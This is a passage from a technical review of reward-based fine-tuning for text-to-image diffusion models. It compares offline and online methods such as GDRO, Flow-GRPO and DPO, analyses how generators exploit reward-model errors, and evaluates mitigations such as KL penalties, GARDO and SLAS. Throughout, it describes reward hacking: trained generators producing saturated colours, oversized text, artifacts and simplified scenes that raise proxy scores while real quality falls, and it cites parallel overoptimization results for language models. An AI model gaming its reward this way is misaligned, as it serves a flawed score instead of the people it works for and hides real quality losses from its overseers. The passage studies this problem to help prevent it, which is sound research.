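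Flow-GRPO's GPU time gives a rough idea of whether that is realistic. If it generated 576 images per step, its stated batch size, it used about 2.3 seconds of GPU time per image on both tasks, including the updates. Wang and colleagues argue that generating images takes most of the compute in online training. On that basis, a single GDRO run with a new dataset could well take more GPU time than a Flow-GRPO run.

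But a stored dataset can serve many runs. Wang and colleagues tested several group sizes, temperatures and values of β, which can be done offline without generating new training images. An online method has to generate its images again for each setting. Offline training could therefore use much less compute for a developer who needs to try many settings, even if it doesn't use less for one who gets them right the first time.

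### How much do fresh images help?

Measuring the effect of fresh images requires changing only the source of the images and keeping the loss, the reward model and the number of updates the same. Deng and colleagues came close to this when they tested PRDP on their set of 45 animal prompts, once with HPSv2 as the reward and once with PickScore.

The online run had 100 rounds, each with 512 newly scored images, for a total of 51,200. The offline run trained on 51,200 scored images from the base model, for the same number of updates. The online run matched the offline run's final score after about 10 rounds, using about 5,120 images and a tenth of the updates, and then kept improving.

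Both runs used the PRDP loss, so the loss can't explain this lead. Fresh images are the obvious explanation, but they differ from the stored ones in quality as well as age. The images improve as the generator does, so later online rounds compare good images with better ones, while the offline run only compares images from the base model.

The measurement is weak because Deng and colleagues judged both runs by the reward they were training on, using the training prompts. The experiment shows that fresh images help raise the proxy reward, but the final online model may have gained some of its lead by exploiting errors in HPSv2 or PickScore. They also show example images that improve during online training, but the comparison has no human ratings or held-out metric.

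*Flow-GRPO* (2025) includes a similar test with three simpler methods. One trains on the highest-scoring image in each group, another trains on all the images but gives more weight to those with higher scores, and the third applies the DPO loss to the best and worst images. The offline versions took their images from the base model throughout, while the online versions switched to a newer copy of the generator every 40 steps.

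Online DPO did better than offline DPO, even though both used the same loss. Training on the best image also improved over time, but reward-weighted training did not. Flow-GRPO beat all of these methods, including the online ones, so its advantage did not come only from using fresh images. Online DPO, the second-best method, was sensitive to its penalty and could collapse when β was very small.

The images in those online runs could be up to 40 steps old. In *OP-GRPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately reuse old images. Their method keeps high-quality paths from earlier rounds, trains on them again, and uses importance weights to correct for changes in the generator since then. Across image and video benchmarks, it matched or beat Flow-GRPO with an average of 34.2% as many training steps.

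Some of that gain may come from selecting good paths rather than reusing them, and the saving in computation may not match the saving in steps. Still, the result suggests that online training may work with images from slightly older versions of the generator, as long as the method corrects for the difference.

### When the stored images are better

Fresh images can also be worse than stored ones. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred images. They tested an online and an offline version of each. The offline versions used human choices from Pick-a-Pic. The online versions generated eight images per prompt, with only 10 denoising steps each to save time.

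The table shows how often each model's images scored higher than the base model's on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and "Aesthetic" is the LAION predictor.

| Metric | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Offline supervised | Online supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 73.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| HPSv2 | 69.8% | 82.5% | 80.7% | 46.6% |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
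| ImageReward | 61.7% | 81.0% | 74.9% | 53.2% |
| Aesthetic | 63.4% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 59.3% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all five metrics, but the reverse was true for supervised training. Online supervised training did worse than even the base model on PickScore and HPSv2. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the pictures in Pick-a-Pic being generally better than those the generator made in 10 steps.

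The explanation fits how the two losses work. Supervised training teaches the generator to imitate everything about the preferred image, including any blur or missing detail caused by the short sampling process. DPO compares two images, so a fault they share has much less influence. The generator can therefore learn which of two compositions is better, even from rough images.

Results for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, fit this account. Averaged over the five metrics, online supervised training beat the original SDXL only 43.1% of the time on Pick-a-Pic prompts and 37.6% of the time on HPSv2 prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 50.9% and 50.5%. A better base model has more quality to lose by imitating rough images. Hu and colleagues don't report offline versions for SDXL, so the comparison between online and offline training is incomplete.

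Online training can still work when the training images are sampled in only a few steps. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, the released Flow-GRPO versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also used 10 steps to collect training images and 40 to generate evaluation images. Flow-GRPO learns from differences in score between images in a group, so it too can learn from images that share the same faults.

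Hu and colleagues conclude that offline supervised training still falls short of preference optimisation, but their results support this only for the online methods. With these stored images, offline supervised training beat offline DPO on four of the five metrics, and by almost 11 percentage points on HPSv2.

### The labels changed too

Another problem with the DPO comparison is that the two versions learned from different sources of preferences. Offline DPO used human choices. Online DPO ranked its eight images with the same five scoring models that appear in the table, averaged the ranks, and trained on the best and worst images, so none of the five is a held-out metric for the online version.

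This probably exaggerates the benefit of fresh images. Online DPO's lead was 19.3 percentage points on ImageReward and 12.7 on HPSv2, but only 4.1 on PickScore. PickScore was trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic, so it is the closest of the five metrics to offline DPO's training data. Its smaller lead suggests that some of the larger leads come from the labels rather than the fresh images, although the metrics may also differ for other reasons.

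Choosing the best and worst of eight images also tends to give a clearer contrast than using a pair that a user happened to see. A cleaner test would be to rank stored groups of eight images with the same five models, train DPO on the best and worst, and have people judge the results. Until someone tests these factors separately, it is hard to attribute the online version's lead to any one of them.

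The supervised results are easier to interpret. The online version scored worse on all five test metrics, even though its training images were selected using those metrics. The quality of the stored images outweighed both that advantage and any benefit from using newly generated images.

### Equal effort or equal score?

The comparisons also differ in when they stop training. Fan and colleagues gave both methods the same number of images, and Deng and colleagues also matched the number of updates. Wang and colleagues instead compared models that had reached the same score.

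Online training raised the reward further in both experiments that gave the methods equal resources. GDRO lost less image quality than Flow-GRPO when the two were compared at the same reward score. These results don't contradict each other, because a method can raise the reward faster and still lose more quality at any given score.

More optimisation clearly contributed to the damage. When Flow-GRPO's OCR score rose from 0.87 to 0.95, its share of the quality votes fell from 17.9% to 8.1%. If Wang and colleagues had shown raters only the final Flow-GRPO model, the offline method would have looked even better, partly because Flow-GRPO had trained for too long. Comparing the methods at the same score of 0.87 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two generators can have the same average reward after changing by very different amounts.

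The four wolves example from earlier shows why. Suppose the base model gets the number right 10% of the time, and its correct pictures come in ten equally common styles. One fine-tuned generator gets the number right 45% of the time and keeps all ten styles equally common. Its KL divergence from the base model is

0.45 · log(0.45 / 0.10) + 0.55 · log(0.55 / 0.90) ≈ 0.41

Another generator is also right 45% of the time, but it draws every correct picture in the same style. The base model made correct pictures in that style only 1% of the time, so the divergence is now

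0.45 · log(0.45 / 0.01) + 0.55 · log(0.55 / 0.90) ≈ 1.44

A reward that only counts wolves gives both generators the same score, even though the second has moved much further from the base model and lost most of its variety. Flow-GRPO's large, upright words may be a similar case, where training settles on one easy way to earn the reward.

The generator p_opt avoids such unnecessary changes, because any other generator with the same average reward has a divergence at least as large. In practice, both offline and online methods only approximate p_opt, and their errors can differ.

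A more informative comparison would therefore measure human preference at several levels of reward and report each model's distance from the base model. Wang and colleagues used the same random seeds for every model, partly to show how far each had shifted, but they published no measurements of that shift. Deng and colleagues already had the models to ask people to compare the finished offline model with the online model after about 10 rounds, when the two had similar rewards. A difference in quality could not then have come simply from a higher reward.

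### How developers combine the two

Developers can combine the two approaches. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training Alibaba's image generator with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO for smaller refinements. The supervised stage uses carefully annotated images that are clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. The team ran DPO on a relatively large scale because offline preference learning scales well and is computationally efficient.

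Tencent's team also used DPO before an online method from the GRPO family. According to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the team used DPO to reduce visual artefacts and physical distortions. MixGRPO, using the company's own reward models, then improved realism, aesthetics and the match with the prompt. The final stage aimed to make the images clearer and more realistic. It combined SRPO, an online method guided by gradients, with ReDA, an in-house method that brings the generator closer to a distribution of high-reward images.

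This order fits the experimental evidence fairly well. Supervised training benefits from good images from any source, and online methods can then work on the improved generator's remaining faults. But developers might choose this order even if another gave better images, because it makes sense to do as much as possible first with the method that needs less compute. Testing the order would require training the same base model with the stages rearranged, using equal compute, and asking people to compare the results.

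## Why is a fixed reward model a problem?

A reward model learns from a finite set of human choices, so its scores are most reliable for images like those in the set. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning can quickly lead a generator to produce images unlike these, for which the scores mean little. The set may also be out of date before fine-tuning starts. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that current reward models were typically trained on images from older generators.

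### How training finds the errors

Write the score again as r = q + e, where q is true quality and e is the reward model's error. The formula for the optimal generator becomes

p_opt(x | c) = p_base(x | c) · exp(q / β) · exp(e / β) / Z(c)

If two images are equally good and equally likely under the base model, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5 and scores the other correctly, then with β = 0.1 the trained generator is 148 times as likely to produce the overrated one. An image underrated by 0.5 would be 148 times less likely than the correctly scored one. So even if the reward model's errors average zero over the base model's images, they won't average zero over the trained generator's images.

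If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the reward model overrates the trained generator's images by s²/β on average. These errors make the improvement look larger than it is, but quality still rises because the factor exp(q/β) also favours good images. Quality falls only if the features that raise the score also damage the picture.

When a flaw raises an image's score, a fixed reward model keeps giving it the same high score however often it appears. People would soon notice that every picture had the same garish colours, but the training loop doesn't use their feedback.

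Offline training stores the reward model's errors as labels. In GDRO, the reward model scored 16 images per prompt once, so an overrated image stays near the top of its group for the whole run. Scores can also be too low. Wang and colleagues show an image whose words are correct but so slanted that the text-recognition program gave it only 0.50 out of 1. In a stored group, that score would train the generator to avoid a correct picture. Diffusion-DPO trained on human choices has no reward network to exploit, but its labels are just as fixed.

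Online training can find errors in the reward model that scoring stored images would not reveal. The generator makes variations on images that scored well, the reward model scores them, and the generator then varies the best of those. Repeating this can lead to something like the overrated glitch from the earlier example.

### A formal definition

He and colleagues use a definition of reward hacking that they credit to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. Let J(p, r) be the average proxy reward of the images that generator p makes, and J(p, q) their average true quality. The proxy r is hackable with respect to the base model if

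J(p, q) < J(p_base, q) for some p that maximises J(p, r)

Under this definition, a reward model is hackable if a generator that gets the highest possible score can make worse images than the base model. The definition includes no KL penalty, so p makes only top-scoring images, and a single bad image with the top score is enough to make the reward model hackable. Most reward models in use probably meet this standard. A reward model can be hackable even if a particular training run did not make the images worse.

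Suppose a prompt asks for a shop front with a name on the sign, and the reward is OCR accuracy. The base model misspells the name in 60% of its images, which have an average OCR score of 0.4 and a true quality of 0.3. In another 39%, it writes the name correctly on a natural-looking sign. These images have a true quality of 0.9 and an average OCR score of 0.9, since the OCR program sometimes misreads a letter. In the remaining 1%, the model fills the picture with giant letters, which score 1.0 but have a true quality of 0.1. The reward is hackable because the generator with the highest score makes only giant letters, which lowers the average quality from the base model's 0.53 to 0.1.

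The definition is also stricter about harm than the everyday meaning of the term. A run whose score rises while image quality falls may still make better images than the base model.

### Why the score and quality rise together at first

The table shows the optimal generator for the shop sign as the KL penalty gets weaker.

| β | Images with giant letters | Mean OCR score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
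| Base model | 1% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 79% | 0.98 | 0.27 |

At first, the easiest way to raise the score is to fix the spelling, which also improves the picture. By β = 0.1, nearly every name is spelled correctly, and the only way left to raise the score is to make the letters bigger. The score then rises by 0.08 while quality drops by two thirds.

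An exact rule describes the turning point. For the optimal generator, the average of any measurement m changes with 1/β at the rate

d E[m] / d(1/β) = Cov(r, m)

Here Cov(r, m) is the covariance between the proxy reward and m over the images the generator makes at that value of β. If m is the proxy reward, the covariance is its variance, which is never negative, so the score cannot fall. If m is true quality, it rises while better images tend to score higher and falls once they tend to score lower. A reward model's accuracy on its own test set is therefore a poor guide to what happens late in training, because the generator is by then making images it didn't make before.

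Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold score followed

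d · (a − b · d) for choosing the best of many answers

d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so anyone who knew a and b could work out when to stop.

Image researchers have since measured similar curves. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, tracked a proxy score and a gold score while training with Flow-GRPO. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score soon began to decline continuously. The BRAID comparison run described earlier also improved before it collapsed. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that hacking can appear very early when the reward is a rule that a program checks.

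These curves are plotted against training time, which depends on the learning rate and batch size, so results from different papers aren't directly comparable. Finding a similar law for image generators would require gold scores at known distances from the base model, for reward models of several sizes.

### What each kind of reward produces

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator with different rewards and compared the damage. They used Janus-Pro, which builds an image token by token, as a language model writes text, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards:

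- HPSv2, for human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Across eight metrics tracked during training, some of which overlapped with the training rewards, each generator mostly improved on those similar to its own reward. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered the preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. Training on HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score but made objects and their relations less accurate, and that generator's metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

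The pictures changed in ways that fit each reward. Training with HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and adding Grounding DINO did not fix this. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. *NormGuard* (2026) also lists over-sharpening and unnatural lighting as results of training on PickScore or HPS.

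The reports disagree about how reward models affect detail in images. Shen and colleagues cite earlier findings that these reward models give higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail, but Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, found that training on PickScore added too much texture. Both could be true, because a reward model's bias among ordinary images may differ from its bias among the unusual images that optimisation produces.

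Rewards that check whether an image matches the prompt cause a different problem. When Hong and colleagues trained generators with Grounding DINO or ORM, the generators made simpler scenes with the object in the middle, which are easy to recognise but less varied and realistic. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that training on GenEval alone also tended to simplify the composition and remove backgrounds. A detector doesn't score the background, so the generator can leave it out without lowering its reward.

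All four of Hong and colleagues' rewards also led to structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people judged free of artifacts and one that had them. The table shows each reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scored the clean image higher, counting a tie as half.

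| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Artifact image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

Grounding DINO and HPSv2 have similar accuracies but different faults. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs, but when the scores differed, it was right 78% of the time. Artifacts mostly don't affect its score, so training on it lets them spread without actively encouraging them. HPSv2 always gave the two images different scores, but in almost half the pairs it scored the image with the artifact higher, which would have rewarded the generator for the artifact.

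Whether the generators ended up worse than the base model depended on their size. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge, training on HPSv2 raised the smaller model's realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.47. By this measure, only the larger model meets the formal standard for harm. A weak generator has many faults that even a crude reward can fix, while a strong one starts closer to the point where a higher reward score stops meaning better images. This pattern is worrying for developers who train better generators against old reward models, although the evidence comes from two sizes of one model and an automatic judge.

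### Why the images become more alike

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and no KL penalty, using OCR accuracy as the reward in one run and GenEval in the other. They measured variety as the average distance between the features of images generated from the same prompt.

| Measure | Base model | Trained on OCR | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR accuracy | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
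| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| Variety | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

Variety fell by 17% in the OCR run and 29% in the GenEval run. The lower aesthetic, PickScore and HPSv3 scores suggest that the images also got worse, although training on GenEval slightly improved OCR accuracy.

Errors in the reward model don't explain all of the lost variety. In the wolves example, drawing every correct picture in one style earned the same score as keeping all ten styles, and only the KL divergence reflected the difference.

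Errors in the reward model then make the loss worse. If one colour scheme or layout scores slightly too high, training concentrates on it for every prompt. In a group method such as GRPO, once all the images in a group have the same flaw, the flaw no longer affects their relative scores, so training cannot remove it by comparing them.

### Could the sampler be to blame?

Wang and Yu offer a different explanation for some of the damage. They blame the excess noise that builds up when Flow-GRPO's sampler replaces old noise with new in large steps. A step from t to t − Δ should leave noise of size t − Δ, but the actual size is

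√( (t − Δ)² + (σ_t · Δ)² / t + (σ_t² · Δ / 2t)² )

The two extra terms are positive whenever σ_t is positive. With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting, the step from t = 0.2 to t = 0.1 leaves a noise level of 0.131 instead of 0.100. The finished training images look grainy, so the reward model may rank them wrongly, and the generator then learns from the wrong ranking. Users get images from the noise-free sampler, whose images the reward model never scored.

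Wang and Yu's alternative, CPS, sets the size of the old noise to (t − Δ) · cos(ηπ/2) and the size of the new noise to (t − Δ) · sin(ηπ/2), where η controls the randomness. The squares of sine and cosine add to one, so the total noise level is always correct. On FLUX.1-dev, training with CPS reached a PickScore of 24.25, compared with 23.90 for Flow-GRPO.

Wang and Yu acknowledge that a higher PickScore doesn't mean less reward hacking. Their optimised images often had excessive detail, and they list reward hacking among the remaining problems. When they trained on GenEval without a KL penalty, both samplers led to serious degradation or collapse. Cleaner training images may help the generator exploit the reward model faster, because they make the reward model's scores a more precise guide.

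Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *PRECISE*. They confirm the excess noise and find that CPS makes images less varied than they should be, because it replaces each uncertain clean image with an average guess. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a step of their own sampler had about a tenth the error of a Flow-GRPO-style step. They then trained with each sampler for 3,000 steps, using PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score as rewards.

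| Sampler, 10 steps per image | PickScore (trained on) | ImageReward (held out) | UnifiedReward (held out) | Aesthetic (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 23.24 | 1.627 | 0.652 | 6.53 |
| CPS | 23.67 | 1.607 | 0.650 | 6.67 |
| PRECISE | 23.75 | 1.615 | 0.654 | 6.65 |

Removing the excess noise noticeably improved only the aesthetic score among the held-out scores, which suggests that the noise did not cause most of the damage. With 30 steps per image, where the excess is smaller, the aesthetic gap between Flow-GRPO and PRECISE shrank from 0.12 to 0.03, as expected if the sampler's noise lowers that score. Zou and colleagues also saw noise artifacts in Flow-GRPO's images after 10-step training, so the sampler probably causes some of the grain. However, they trained each version only once and had no human raters.

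Damage also appears without added sampling noise. Hong and colleagues' token-by-token generator has no denoising sampler, yet it developed saturated colours and artifacts. GDRO doesn't add noise during generation either, and its images still lost coherence and style, as measured by UnifiedReward. At equal training scores, those losses were between 26% and 65% as large as Flow-GRPO's, depending on the task and the rating. The difference can't simply be attributed to the sampler, because the two methods differ in many other ways. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025), by contrast, more noise during training improved images generated without added noise.

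Other researchers attribute over-optimisation to different parts of the algorithm. Wang, Liang and colleagues trace it to PPO's clipping. The typical probability ratio between the new and old generators falls below 1, so the ratio for images with a positive advantage rarely reaches the upper limit, and training can push these images too far. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) attributes it to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which inflates tiny score differences. When He and colleagues left out this division, HPSv3 fell by 1.38 instead of 1.59 in the OCR run, so the division explains only a small part of the decline.

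Clipping and normalisation affect how strongly training pushes toward a high score. They don't explain why a bad image has a high score, so these accounts complement the reward-model explanation more than they compete with it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's method could separate the sampler's effect from the reward model's. Researchers would treat a large reward model's scores as correct and train a smaller reward model on them. They would then train one generator on the large model's scores with Flow-GRPO's sampler, and another on the small model's scores with an accurate sampler. In the first run, the reward has no error by definition, so any loss of quality in noise-free images must come from the training method. Repeating that run with an accurate sampler would show how much of the loss the excess noise caused. In the second run, if the small model's score rose while the large model's fell,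 that would show reward hacking can occur without the excess noise. Researchers would also need to compare the images themselves, since the large model may not detect every artifact.

### When the test metric has the same bias

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with three existing methods and compared automatic metrics with human ratings. Trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale, with five annotators for each prompt. The last two columns show how often they gave the top rating.

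| Model | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism rated excellent | Overall rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |

PickScore and ImageReward rose for all three methods, although neither was the training reward, while the share of images that people rated excellent overall fell. Anyone relying only on the two preference metrics would have concluded that every method worked. The drops in human ratings are small in absolute terms, and Shen and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, but the disagreement with the metrics is consistent.

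This can happen because, by the covariance rule, a held-out metric rises whenever it is positively correlated with the training reward among the generator's images, whether the correlation comes from true quality or a shared error. HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP, and their training images overlap in style. If two reward models both score saturated colours too highly, training on one will raise the other's score.

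*E-GRPO* (2026) reports that training on HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score together improved ImageReward by 32.4% and PickScore by 4.4% compared with DanceGRPO, and takes this as evidence of less reward hacking. But both metrics also rose in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where people liked the images less. The percentages also mean little because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary.

A metric is also no longer held out if it influences training in some way other than as the reward. GARDO uses the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to decide which images should get a KL penalty, then includes both among its "unseen" metrics. PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer tests of GARDO. The plain GRPO runs in the earlier table didn't use the aesthetic predictor or ImageReward in training, so both are still held out for those runs.

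A metric from a different family doesn't help if it can't detect the fault. DeQA, which rates image quality, rose from 4.29 to 4.35 with DanceGRPO while the human ratings fell. DeQA picked the clean image only 51% of the time in Hong and colleagues' artifact test.

A metric that shares the training reward's errors is still useful when its score falls. The shared errors push the score up during training, so a fall is a strong warning. A rise could come from better images or from the shared errors, and only a test without those errors, such as a blind comparison by people, can distinguish the two.

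## Can training against a fixed reward model be made safer?

Several methods reduce reward hacking without changing the reward model's weights. Some limit how far the generator can move from the base model, and others change how training turns scores into updates.

### Strengthening the KL penalty

In the earlier example with plain, detailed and rare images, the ideal generator made the rare type 72% of the time at β = 0.25. The table shows the results for larger values of β.

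| β | Plain | Detailed | Rare | Mean quality if rare is excellent | Mean quality if rare is a glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% | 24% | 72% | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 44% | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Doubling β to 0.5 cuts the rare type's multiplier, exp(3/β), from about 163,000 to 403. If the rare type is a glitch, quality ends up modestly above the base model's 0.10 instead of collapsing. If the rare type is excellent, most of the possible gain is lost. The stronger penalty also holds back detailed images, even though the reward model scores them correctly. The penalty depends only on how far the generator has moved from the base model, so it is the same for good and bad changes of the same size.

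In the experiments described earlier, a KL penalty kept the aesthetic score high on the green rabbit prompt, but a weak KL penalty didn't stop PRDP from ignoring its prompts when it trained on the LAION aesthetic score.

In an experiment by He and colleagues, a KL penalty prevented a drop in a held-out metric but reduced the gain in the training reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without a KL penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but HPSv3, the held-out metric, fell from 9.70 to 6.91. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, HPSv3 rose to 10.17, but GenEval reached only 0.81.

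Because these runs had the same number of steps, some of the protection may come from slower training. A test with DiffusionNFT, another online method, supports this, because a penalty of β = 0.04 delayed much of the damage but prevented only part of it. After 400 steps, the model had a GenEval score of 0.72 and a PickScore of 22.54, slightly above the base model's 22.40. By 1,200 steps, GenEval had reached 0.90, but PickScore had dropped to 21.96. HPSv3 also fell, though it stayed above the base model's value.

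A counting task shows how a penalty can block real improvement. He et al. trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten or eleven, which the base model almost never got right.

| Model | Accuracy on trained task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
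| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The stronger penalty prevented most of the progress on ten objects. The weaker one barely reduced that progress, although it still slowed learning on the trained task.

### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, He and colleagues' own method, applies the KL penalty only to images whose scores look untrustworthy. Two other models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, also score every image. Let w be the share of the batch that an image beats on a given score. The image's uncertainty is then

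U(x) = w(training reward) − average of w(LAION) and w(ImageReward)

Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on OCR accuracy but only 30% on the LAION score and 40% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.35, which gives 0.60 and suggests that the OCR score overrates the image. At first, GARDO penalises the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. It raises that share by a tenth when average uncertainty rises above its recent range, and lowers it by a tenth when average uncertainty falls below that range.

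In principle, a selective penalty can work much better than a general one. Suppose the rare type is a glitch, and training applies the penalty β · log(p/p_base) only to glitches, with β = 0.5. The optimal generator then makes detailed images 99.8% of the time and glitches 0.2% of the time, so mean quality is 0.99. With the same penalty on every image, mean quality was only 0.39.

However, GARDO's penalty is only as reliable as the other scorers. If they also overrate the glitch, GARDO does not penalise it, and the optimum is a generator that produces only the glitch. If the rare type is excellent but they underrate it, GARDO penalises a real improvement.

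GARDO also updates the reference model from which the penalty measures distance. It starts with the base model and switches to a copy of the current generator whenever the measured divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates at the latest. According to He and colleagues, a reference that never changes increasingly holds training back.

Resetting the reference weakens the penalty, as the formula for p_opt shows. If training with a penalty on every image reaches its optimum, the new generator is proportional to p_base · exp(r/β). Resetting the reference and training to the optimum again gives p_base · exp(2r/β), and n rounds give p_base · exp(n · r/β), the same as a single run with β divided by n. In the rare-type example, two rounds at β = 0.5 bring the rare share back to 72%. GARDO resets the reference before training reaches an optimum, but its resets still remove any fixed limit on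 the total distance from the base model.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, that a reference following the generator too closely lets the generator drift, which can amplify reward hacking. Their method keeps a moving reference for the main loss but adds a KL penalty toward the fixed pre-trained model. The strength of this penalty adapts to the reward, so that the generator can learn quickly at first without exploiting the reward model's flaws later.

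### Rewarding variety, but only in good images

The last part of GARDO is meant to keep the generator from producing only one kind of picture. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, turns each image in a group into a vector of features. An image's diversity score d is the distance from its vector to the nearest other vector in the group. GARDO multiplies the image's advantage by d only if the advantage is positive.

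For example, an image with an advantage of 1.18 that is nearly a copy of another image (d = 0.05) has its advantage cut to 0.06. A more distinctive image with an advantage of 0.39 and d = 0.30 ends up with 0.12, so training favours it over the higher-scoring near-copy. Negative advantages don't change, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

The table shows the results on GenEval, with the penalised and unpenalised GRPO runs for comparison.

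| Model, after 2,000 steps | GenEval (trained on) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the training score of unpenalised GRPO and avoided most of the damage, but PickScore and HPSv3, the two fairest held-out metrics here, still ended slightly below the base model's scores. On the OCR task, GARDO kept both metrics at about the base model's level for 600 steps while OCR accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.92. By 1,400 steps, OCR accuracy was 0.96 and both metrics had begun to fall.

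The gain in variety is less certain than it looks because the diversity factor and the variety measure both use DINOv3 features, so variety is not a held-out metric. GARDO also didn't preserve variety in every setting. With DiffusionNFT as the underlying method, it improved PickScore and HPSv3 over the base model, but variety fell by a third, to 14.57.

The extra scorers are small, so they add little computation. He and colleagues found that training directly on a mixture of 80% OCR accuracy, 10% LAION score and 10% ImageReward raised OCR accuracy much more slowly than GARDO, which uses LAION score and ImageReward only to decide where the penalty applies.

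### Ignoring small differences in score

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* proposes another change to the update, called SLAS. SLAS drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation and raises each image's gap from the group average to a power above one:

A_i = sign(r_i − mean) · |r_i − mean|^(1 + γ), with γ > 0

With γ = 1, a gap ten times as large produces an advantage a hundred times as large, so small gaps, which may be noise, have very little influence. SLAS then divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch to keep the updates at a workable size.

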